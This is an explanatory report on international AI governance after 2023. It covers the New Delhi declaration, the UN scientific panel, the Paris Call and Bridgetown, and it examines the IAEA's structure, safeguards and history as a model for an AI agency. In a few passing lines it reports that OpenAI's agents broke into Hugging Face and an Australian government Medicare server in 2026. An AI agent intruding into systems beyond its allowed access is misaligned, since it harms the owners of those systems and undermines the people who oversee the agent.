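India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, held the next one in New Delhi in February 2026. About ninety states and international organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration deals mainly with spreading the benefits of AI, and everything in it is voluntary. The American delegation could endorse it and still declare at the summit that it totally rejected global governance of AI. Companies separately promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their models and to test them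 in more languages. These promises are worthwhile, but they commit companies to much less than the promise in Seoul to hold back a dangerous model.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created two bodies for non-military AI in August 2025, without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups.

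The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly voted to appoint the panel's members. The 117 states in favour included China, Russia and most American allies, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States signed the New Delhi declaration about a week later, so it was objecting to a UN body with a continuing role, not to every large forum.

The UN has achieved most on participation. The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, included 111 countries that António Guterres counted as new to AI discussions, more than half of the UN's members. Attendance alone does not improve safety, but the panel has since done work that a group of rich countries might have neglected. On 22 November it published a brief on helping countries build AI capacity, which recommends that they test systems in their own languages. allAfrica reports that models still perform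 far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. This agrees with what the institutes, the smallest of the forums, found in their ten-language exercise.

### From Evian to the Paris Call

In June 2026 France had another chance to lead when it hosted the G7 summit in Evian. This was a small meeting of democracies that company heads also attended, so it should have supported the case for forums of like-minded countries. But the previous week the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company had taken them offline to comply.

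Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that such models could be dangerous, but called its response "strictly nationalist", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). He asked the US not to keep the best AI to itself, and said France would spend more on its own industry in case cooperation failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum to set accepted testing standards. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, said the participants had discussed several proposals and that "the consensus was we need something". Macron said the G7 members agreed that authoritarian states should not get the most advanced systems, but allies could not rely on getting them either.

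Macron tried again on 9 November with a different guest list. ABC Color, citing the French presidency, reports that the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone took part, some by video. Executives from seven companies joined them, along with Bengio, other researchers and representatives of the UN and the OECD. The United States sent Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Seven weeks earlier, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

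The meeting produced the Paris Call. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish report based on a statement by the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the first signatories:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
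- **Civil society groups and research institutes:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also named Japan as a supporter, but Japan is not on the Canadian list. Britain and Sierra Leone took part but were not among the first to sign.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Executives from Google and Meta had been at the lunch in Evian. The other eight developers that the Associated Press named there all signed in November, as did Microsoft and Hugging Face. The new text covers less of the industry than the company commitments made in Seoul, which Google, Meta and Zhipu had all signed.

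### What the Paris Call asks of its signatories

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites many earlier efforts, including the Seoul commitments, the G7 meeting in Evian and the Norwegian–Finnish call. Its signatories agreed on the need for a predictable regulatory framework, quick results on transparency and incident reporting, and rigorous evaluation standards. They also made commitments in three areas.

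First, governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The tests will cover malicious uses, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They will also cover loss of control. Signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in one public repository. Anyone comparing two companies' models currently has to work through separate documents that describe different tests, so a common format would be an improvement.

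The second area is warning. The signatories will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control, and consider a dedicated international mechanism for this. Governments plan to open confidential channels for employees to report dangers without fear of retaliation. If such a warning system had existed in the summer of 2026, Australia might have heard about the Medicare intrusion through an agreed channel, but only after OpenAI had noticed it.

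The third is responsibility. Developers will publish the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build in ways to interrupt their operation. Policymakers will clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Mia Mottley raised this question in Bridgetown with her example of a hacked bank, but the signatories promised only to clarify the answer.

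The declaration is new in that states and companies signed one text, which assigns duties to both. The French presidency presented it as the first to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response, ABC Color reports. That claim needs some qualification, because 16 companies had already made joint commitments in Seoul.

### "Lacks teeth"

Stanciuc reports that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris research and advocacy group, said the Paris Call lacked teeth, and notes that it contains no shared risk limits. CeSIA had helped organise a 2025 appeal for international "red lines" that AI must not cross, so this was the omission it was most likely to notice. The omission is serious because a developer can test a model, publish an alarming result and release the model anyway without breaking its promise. Thirty months after ministers in Seoul undertook to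 work on common thresholds, a smaller and more willing group still had no such thresholds.

The declaration also has no means of enforcement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's announcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the declaration's contents, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* cast doubt on how effective the commitments could be without the United States and China.

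These critics are right about the current text, but several of its promises are specific enough for outsiders to check. They will be able to see whether the public repository exists and whether a company has let independent experts in. A government could also write these duties into its own law, which would make them legally binding, unlike the declaration. The EU is best placed to do this because it already regulates general-purpose models, and France and the Netherlands could press for it there.

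Governments that took part but did not sign at first gave some indication of how much cooperation they wanted. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured closer exchanges on assessing risk but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and planned to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. That would bring the subject to a group that includes the United States, China and Russia, none of which has signed this text.

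Two weeks later, Macron counted three times as many heads of state and government among the signatories, but only 11 AI leaders, up from ten. The additional governments give the text more legitimacy, but most have no frontier developer to supervise, so Google's signature would probably do more for safety than signatures from another dozen countries.

### Bridgetown

The UN and Barbados brought together a much broader group on 23 November. They issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity in their own name, urging governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua. Participants also proposed that countries in the same region share graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run models. Each country would then have a basic level of computing power and could use part of it to test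 models itself.

Guterres's larger request was for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework within a year. According to allAfrica, it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot implement these alone. He also wanted countries to learn about serious incidents and near misses elsewhere. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because these are more common than disasters and reveal the same weaknesses.

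According to Berliner Zeitung, Guterres asked for compatible national approaches rather than a single model for every country, and pointed to a UN network of 27 centres of expertise in five regions that could help. Many governments could accept a request this modest. It is close in substance to the Paris Call, which covers independent tests and incident reports. The Paris Call has named signatories, but nobody has yet taken on any duty under the Bridgetown text.

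It is also unclear who will join. Berliner Zeitung cites an article by Renata Dwan and the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, who helped organise the summit. In it, Gill pointed out that neither the United States nor China had backed earlier major safety initiatives. The framework would probably go through the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a text without either country, as it did when it appointed the scientific panel. The second Global Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, would be a convenient place to present a draft. The framework could help a hundred governments ask their suppliers better questions, but it could not force American or Chinese laboratories to disclose anything.

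Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it also needed to spread faster in the Global South. Many of the governments present probably shared both concerns. Countries that build little AI tend to ask for access as well as protection, and the summit's closing text reflects both aims.

### How far membership explains the results

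At first sight, the record fits the trade-off between broad membership and deep cooperation. The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only summit texts that both the United States and China have signed, and neither required much of them. A network of ten members ran the joint tests, and two governments worked together to test models before release.

But membership can't be the whole explanation, because too much else changed between these meetings. The Paris summit of 2025 had more guests than the one in Seoul, but its host also wanted to talk about investment. A summit of ten countries with that agenda would not have agreed on risk thresholds either. The American government also changed between the two summits, and Trump's officials might have rejected a text that Biden's would have signed.

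At Macron's first Paris meeting, in February 2025, about sixty signatories, including China, agreed to a text with no new duties for developers. At his second, in November 2026, six states and ten companies agreed to independent tests and ways of shutting models down. The stronger agreement may be due to the much smaller group, or to what happened between the meetings. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government server, and companies that had once resisted outside scrutiny were asking for international standards. The larger group might also have signed a stronger text in November 2026.

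Who takes part also affects the kind of result, whatever the number of participants. Testers can run tests, ministers mostly produce statements, and only companies can promise to open their models. Companies attended and made pledges at the meetings in Seoul, New Delhi and Paris, although these meetings had very different sizes and political memberships.

The size of the group does less to explain why the promise made in Seoul went unfulfilled. If disagreement among 27 governments had been the obstacle to shared thresholds, the ten allies who had met the day before could have set thresholds among themselves. They already had a declaration, a network of testers and most of the leading companies outside China, and no reluctant state could have blocked them, but they set no thresholds. The likely reasons are that they found it technically hard to say when a model becomes too dangerous and that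 none of them wanted to bind its own companies first, and inviting fewer countries solves neither problem.

The Paris Call may be a better test of whether a broad group can keep a fairly demanding promise, because its membership is growing while its text stays the same. The group will have kept that promise if the new signatories submit results to the public repository in the agreed format. If only the first few signatories do so, a small group will be doing the work and the others will only have signed.

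## How does the IAEA work, and how was it created?

The IAEA can send inspectors to countries, which none of the forums that governments have used for AI since 2023 can do. This is the main reason advocates of an AI agency keep mentioning it. The IAEA's founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, gives it the job of promoting nuclear technology as well as inspecting it. The Agency belongs to the UN family of organisations but has its own members, budget and governing bodies.

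### Who runs the Agency

The IAEA reported having 180 members in September 2025, with one more about to join. All members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. The conference admits new members, approves the budget and elects most of the Board of Governors, a group of 35 states that makes the main decisions.

Countries join the Board by designation or election. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has none of those ten, the Board also designates that region's most advanced member. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, counts 13 designated seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, 11 each year, and reserves most of these seats for particular regions, including five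 for Latin America and four for Africa. Those elected in 2025 included Belgium, Saudi Arabia, Niger and Togo, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*.

Countries qualify for designated seats on the IAEA's Board of Governors by their nuclear technology, whatever their political system. In practice, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France always hold designated seats, but elected members outnumber designated ones.

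No state has a veto on the Board. A simple majority of those voting decides most questions, and the budget needs two thirds. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, even though Russia and China voted against. The remaining member of the 35-seat Board did not vote because it was behind with its payments, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Under the Statute, a member that owes two years' contributions loses its vote unless the General Conference makes an exception.

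The Board appoints a Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has held the post since 2019. He manages the staff, including the inspectors. Staff may not take instructions from any government and must not disclose industrial secrets they learn. The Director General answers to the Board, so he can warn governments about a country but cannot decide how they respond.

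### How inspectors check nuclear material

The Agency's system of accounting, monitoring and inspection is called safeguards, and it resembles a financial audit:

1. The state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and describes the plants that handle it. It reports later changes.
2. Inspectors visit the plants, count items, weigh containers and measure radiation to check the declaration. They also take samples for laboratories to analyse.
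3. They seal containers and equipment that should stay shut, and install cameras. If they later find a broken seal or a gap in the recording, they know that somebody may have moved material.
4. At regular intervals, usually once a year, the plant's operator measures everything on the site, and the inspectors compare the result with the books.

The books balance if the following figure is close to zero:

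material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a facility starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. It should hold 90 kg. If the inspectors measure 89.6 kg, 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. The usual causes are small measurement errors or material stuck in pipes, so the inspectors have to judge whether these can explain the whole gap.

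Inspectors also need to know how large a loss would be dangerous. The Agency uses a measure called the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235, compared with less than 1% for natural uranium.

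The Agency uses the figures to plan its inspections. It aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity before a state could turn the material into a weapon. Inspectors therefore check fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium about once a month, but ordinary reactor fuel much less often. The figures are not a safe limit. Some physicists have long argued that a country with a good design could build a bomb with less.

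Journalists use the same measure. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that before the attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is between ten and eleven times 25 kg.

Accounting becomes less reliable as plants get larger. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such a plant have to rely much more on cameras, seals and frequent checks than on the yearly balance.

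In October 2026, Grossi told the Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field over the previous year, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. That is an average of about ten days per location. About 250,000 significant quantities of material were under safeguards.

### From an inspection to the Security Council

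An inspector who finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement reports this to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to correct the breach at once. The Board must also report the breach to all members of the Agency and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

ABP Live's opinion article *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that under the Statute the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but the Board decides when a violation is serious enough to count and, in practice, how long to wait before reporting it.

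The Agency has few penalties of its own, and it cannot fine a state, restrict its trade or seize its uranium. If a state does not correct a breach in a reasonable time, the Board can stop the Agency's help and ask for the return of material and equipment. The General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority. These measures matter only to a government that values the help or the membership.

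Wasil and colleagues explain that the IAEA gives information to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions or approve military action. According to ABP Live, a Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia and China can block Council action even after losing a vote on the IAEA's Board. The Board's finding may still have some effect, because governments can use it to justify their own sanctions.

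### How the founders brought in the Soviet Union

The first attempt at international control of nuclear technology was much more ambitious than the IAEA. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to a UN commission that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities in every country, beginning with the uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator.

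The Soviet Union, which did not yet have the bomb, wanted the United States to destroy its weapons first and refused to give up its veto. It had some reason to be suspicious, since the plan would have stopped Soviet work on a weapon while the Americans kept theirs for an unspecified time. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet consent, and it was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

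President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan in a speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. Governments would contribute nuclear material from their stocks to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. They would not have to disarm or hand over their mines. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes that Eisenhower presented this as a way to share civilian technology and prevent the spread of weapons. He also wanted to make nuclear development look legitimate despite its risks, turn public attention away from the bomb and shape the new international order. Although the Agency began partly as American foreign policy, the Soviet Union also joined.

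The Soviet Union was unenthusiastic at first. In 1954 its officials said that governments should promise not to use nuclear weapons, and only then discuss an agency. The United States went ahead without it, negotiating with seven friendly governments: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Portugal and South Africa. Each country had either an advanced nuclear programme or a supply of uranium. Belgium's uranium came from its colony in the Congo. In the terms of today's debate about AI summits, this was a group of like-minded states chosen for what each could contribute.

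The eight governments could write a draft, but they could not stop the Soviet Union from supplying reactors to other countries without checks. Governments outside the group also disliked having no say in an agency meant for the whole world. In 1955 the United States widened the talks to include the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India, and the twelve revised the draft in Washington early the next year. In October 1956 a conference of 81 states approved the final text of the IAEA Statute. Its annex names the same twelve countries, and six more that the conference would choose, as members of the commission that prepared the Agency's first meetings.

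The founders started small and then admitted others, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom later recommended for agreements in general. But the new members joined before the rules were final and helped shape them. India argued that safeguards would burden the countries that needed help and leave those with nuclear weapons untouched. Soviet delegates often sided with India, and the Soviet Union did not firmly support the Agency's safeguards until about 1963, by which time it was more worried about other countries getting the bomb. Admitting the Soviet Union probably delayed strict checks by several years, but excluding it would have made a later worldwide treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons very hard to achieve.

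The founders also made sure that no single government could stop the Agency by staying away. The Statute would take effect once 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. The Agency could therefore legally have started without either superpower, but both joined, and the Statute came into force on 29 July 1957.

### Help in return for checks

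Countries accepted inspections because they wanted help with nuclear projects. Under the Statute, a member can ask the Agency to supply fuel or equipment for a peaceful project, or to find a supplier. The Board considers whether the project is useful and safe. If the Board approves it, the state signs an agreement promising not to use the help for any military purpose and accepting safeguards on the project.

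These checks covered only the project, not the rest of the country's nuclear activities. A member that asked the Agency for nothing did not have to accept inspections. The Agency applied its first safeguards in 1959, to uranium for a small Japanese research reactor. Most countries preferred to get reactors and fuel directly from the United States, the Soviet Union or another supplier, so the Agency never became the store of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described.

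The IAEA's help with medicine, farming and water supplies still gives countries without nuclear power a reason to belong. It means the Agency does more than police countries for the nuclear powers, and it gives poorer members a stake in the budget. Wasil and colleagues found a similar exchange in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which supports peaceful chemistry as well as inspecting factories.

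The weakness of the bargain is that peaceful help can also bring a country closer to a weapon. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada had relied on India's promise to use the reactor peacefully. The reactor was not under Agency safeguards, so the test was not a failure of inspection.

### How the checks became compulsory

The 1957 Statute provided for inspectors but did not require most countries to admit them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, added that requirement. Members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept Agency safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China)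 could join without giving up their arsenals, though the treaty required its members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

The Agency's members then negotiated a model "comprehensive safeguards agreement", which each non-nuclear member of the NPT had to conclude. It required the state to declare all its nuclear material, including what it had obtained without the Agency's help. A later model agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, gave inspectors more information and access to more places.

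| Year | Event | Years after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch presents his plan | 1 |
| 1953 | Eisenhower proposes an agency | 8 |
| 1957 | The IAEA Statute takes effect | 12 |
| 1970 | The NPT takes effect | 25 |
| 1972 | The Agency publishes the model for comprehensive safeguards | 27 |
| 1984 | China joins the IAEA | 39 |
| 1997 | The Board approves the model Additional Protocol | 52 |

The intervals start at the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, after which no government could doubt what the technology could do. Röhrlich warns that it is too simple to say this shock persuaded leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several people involved in the early debates thought they could not prevent it. She adds that governments eventually adopted the instruments they were willing to accept, rather than the most foolproof ones.

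In the 27 years before the People's Republic of China joined, the IAEA built up a staff, a set of methods and a system of inspections in dozens of countries. An agency can therefore develop without a major power, but the IAEA did not prevent China from testing a bomb in 1964. China and France did not join the NPT until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

The Agency gained members and stronger powers during the same decades, so its history does not fit a simple trade-off between wide membership and demanding rules. It could do both partly because each new duty came in a separate agreement. A government could belong to the Agency without joining the NPT, or join the NPT without accepting the Additional Protocol. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but some of the countries that worry inspectors most have not.

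### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

Iraq exposed the main gap in the older system, which gave inspectors little authority to look in buildings that a country had not declared. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. But during the 1980s it ran a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, partly at a research complex that inspectors visited. The scale of the programme became clear only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers there.

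An audit can confirm that declared nuclear material is still in place but miss material the state never declared. The Agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which requires a state to report also on activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for tiny particles that reveal past nuclear work. But each government has to agree to the protocol, so a state planning to cheat can refuse it.

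### North Korea and the limits of detection

North Korea admitted the Agency's inspectors in 1992 and said that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so more often than it declared. When the Agency asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported the case to the Security Council in 1993.

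A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's known plutonium programme for several years, then collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Governments had more than a decade's warning from good measurements but did not manage to use it. In September 2026 Grossi called the country's weapons programme a reminder of what happens when states cross red lines, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026).

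South Africa shows what inspectors can do when a government wants to cooperate. It had secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the NPT in 1991. After the government admitted this in 1993, the Agency examined the country's records and sites and found no sign that any of the weapons remained.

### Iran and the loss of access

An exiled opposition group, not the Agency's inspectors, revealed Iran's secret nuclear facilities in 2002. The Agency then investigated, and its Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran did not comply. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief.

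The United States withdrew from that deal in 2018, which IAEA inspectors had no power to prevent. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran at first continued to comply, as IAEA reports confirmed, but complied less as American sanctions tightened.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency, according to the text of its 13 November 2026 report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

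The inspectors returned for a time, and in November 2025 Grossi told the Board that they had inspected many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). Iran's new war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Shafaq News' *IAEA's Grossi urges diplomacy, inspections with Iran* (2026) reports that when Grossi opened the General Conference on 14 September, he said the Agency had done no verification in the field in Iran for more than six months, except for one inspection of the Bushehr power plant in June.

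The Board had reported Iran to the Security Council five days earlier, almost 15 months after finding it in non-compliance. The Board had postponed the referral three times, according to ABP Live. This second referral has so far had much less effect than the one in 2006. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have renewed the mandate of the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for it (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026)). Both countries maintain that the sanctions ended in October 2025. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

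Iran says its attackers created the problem. Its ambassador to the Agency, Reza Najafi, said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", the Arms Control Association reports. A deputy foreign minister said the West was using the disruption caused by the strikes as a pretext for the resolution. This defence does not justify withholding information about the stockpile, or explain the uranium traces, which Iran had failed to account for long before the bombing. But safeguards require a government to tell foreigners exactly where its most sensitive material is, and other governments may now fear that this information could help an attacker.

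Diplomacy has not restored access either. In Cairo in September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on a procedure for inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void that November. A year later, inspectors had visited Bushehr again but had seen no other facility since the new war began. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Tehran refused further inspections until the United States lifted its military threat. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the Agency's November report proposed small technical steps to bring the inspectors back.

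The Agency can say little about the 440.9 kg of uranium, though it believes more than 200 kg is still at one site. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports that on 27 October Grossi told the Security Council he could not verify that Iran had diverted none of its nuclear material. This does not mean the Agency found that it had. He said remote monitoring had shown no attempt to repair the bombed facilities, but added that "nothing replaces access".

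## Why was an IAEA for AI judged a distant prospect?

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a post called *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought AI could conceivably exceed human experts in most fields within ten years, and that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for such systems. The agency would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers released their models. The three wanted it to concentrate on threats to human survival and let individual countries decide questions such as what a chatbot may say.

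Altman had mentioned the IAEA to a US Senate committee a few days earlier. He mainly proposed an American agency to license the most capable models, but he cited the IAEA as a sign that countries could also agree on international rules. He admitted that the idea might sound naive.

In June, António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only the UN's member states could create one. A month later he told the Security Council that a new UN body could be modelled on the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IAEA sends inspectors, ICAO sets standards for civil aviation and the IPCC summarises research, so Guterres had not committed himself to inspections.

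British newspapers reported at about the same time that Rishi Sunak was interested in a global AI authority similar to the IAEA, and that London might host it. Belfield later wrote that academics, companies and states had also proposed an IAEA for AI during these months, but that nobody had offered a substantive plan. The first critics could therefore assess little more than the comparison with the IAEA.

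### Distant or wrong?

Sunak gave one of the earliest verdicts in July 2023, when he told MPs that an alliance including China and Russia was a long way off. He was not speaking about inspectors, but the agency OpenAI had described could hardly work without China. Discussion at the GovAI workshop on the British summit was also cautious. Garfinkel and Heim listed new institutions among the possible aims, but added that states might commit only to "further discussing possibilities". They did not estimate how long an agency would take to set up.

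Specialists in nuclear and security policy were more sceptical. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) argued that states act collectively only once they agree that a threat is credible and agree on how to define it. He wrote that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, although people were working on the question. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) thought the IAEA's inspections had been extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the 1980s, but argued that the method could not be transferred to a technology that is mainly software and has countless uses.

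Stewart's point about consensus is mostly a forecast. If governments have to agree on the danger first, an agency is distant but may become possible later. Afina and Lewis were criticising the design, and political will cannot make a flawed design work. The difference matters to a summit host because officials can usefully prepare for an agency that is merely distant. If the design is wrong, preparing for it takes time away from better ideas, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues.

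Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, took a position between the two. He valued the IAEA's inspections and its centre for nuclear emergencies, but warned against copying the Agency without considering its weaknesses. Belfield defended the design but expected that building it and the other institutions he proposed might take "years or decades".

| Source | Verdict | Main reason | What should happen first or instead |
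|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart | Premature, and a poor model | No consensus on the threat | Research on how AI could cause a catastrophe |
| Afina and Lewis | Wrong design | Software is hard to contain | Staged product approval, as for medicines, and an expert body like the IPCC |
| Wasil | Distant, with limits | No consensus, and enforcement depends on great powers | Efforts to build consensus |
| AI Frontiers | Wrong design | AI has too many uses, and nobody can withhold its ingredients | Standards bodies and existing regulators |
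| Belfield | Sound design, but slow to build | Each step depends on earlier ones | Joint testing, then monitoring |

### What 43 scholarly works found

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, theory or institutions. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports. Some of the works deal with the early years of nuclear technology, others with military strategy, international institutions or national safety rules.

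The IAEA comes up often in the works on institutions, but most of the writers stressed its limits as a model. They cited its trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development, the large role of companies, and the lack of any agreement on the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Many thought it would be inappropriate to copy any single institution. Some expected several overlapping bodies to share the work, which political scientists call a regime complex.

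Scholars can learn from nuclear history even if it offers no plan to copy, and Hatz did not conclude that the comparison is useless. Zaidi and Dafoe, for example, studied the years from 1944 to 1951, when leading figures seriously discussed giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. In normal times such a plan would have looked naive. The lesson is that a crisis can briefly make bold proposals acceptable, and it applies whether or not software resembles uranium.

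Her review leaves out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory closely enough, so we cannot use it to estimate what share of all experts favour an agency. It probably overrepresents people who take the nuclear comparison seriously. Their doubts about an IAEA for AI are therefore more significant, because these scholars had gone looking for useful precedents.

### No second Hiroshima

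No event has shown what AI can do as plainly as Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI. They feared that talk of catastrophe was distracting from documented harm to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. In late 2024, Wasil pointed to credible experts who were very worried, but they still disagreed about whether, when and how the worst dangers would appear.

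Belfield replied that governments could produce the missing evidence by testing models. If a test found that a model helped an amateur make a pathogen, officials would no longer have to speculate. He also thought the main governments already agreed to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security.

The history of the IAEA is another reason to doubt that a shock would be decisive. Baruch's plan failed only 16 months after Hiroshima. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviewed, the NPT became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. They doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers agree on what stability between them would mean. On this view, an AI disaster in a third country might alarm everyone without leading to an agency.

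The objection had weakened by December 2026. At the UN General Assembly that September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, Global Issues reports. The summer's intrusions by AI agents gave them real cases to cite. These cases caused little known damage and do not prove that AI could kill millions, so the strict claim by Afina and Lewis may still hold. But Stewart's condition was that states regard the danger as credible, and many now do, though they disagree about how great it is. President Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to manage carefully.

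### Companies own the technology

Governments ran the nuclear programmes of the 1940s and could negotiate over plants they controlled. Companies build today's frontier models, own most of the data centres and employ most of the people who understand the models. A treaty on AI would bind states, and each state would have to make its companies accept inspections.

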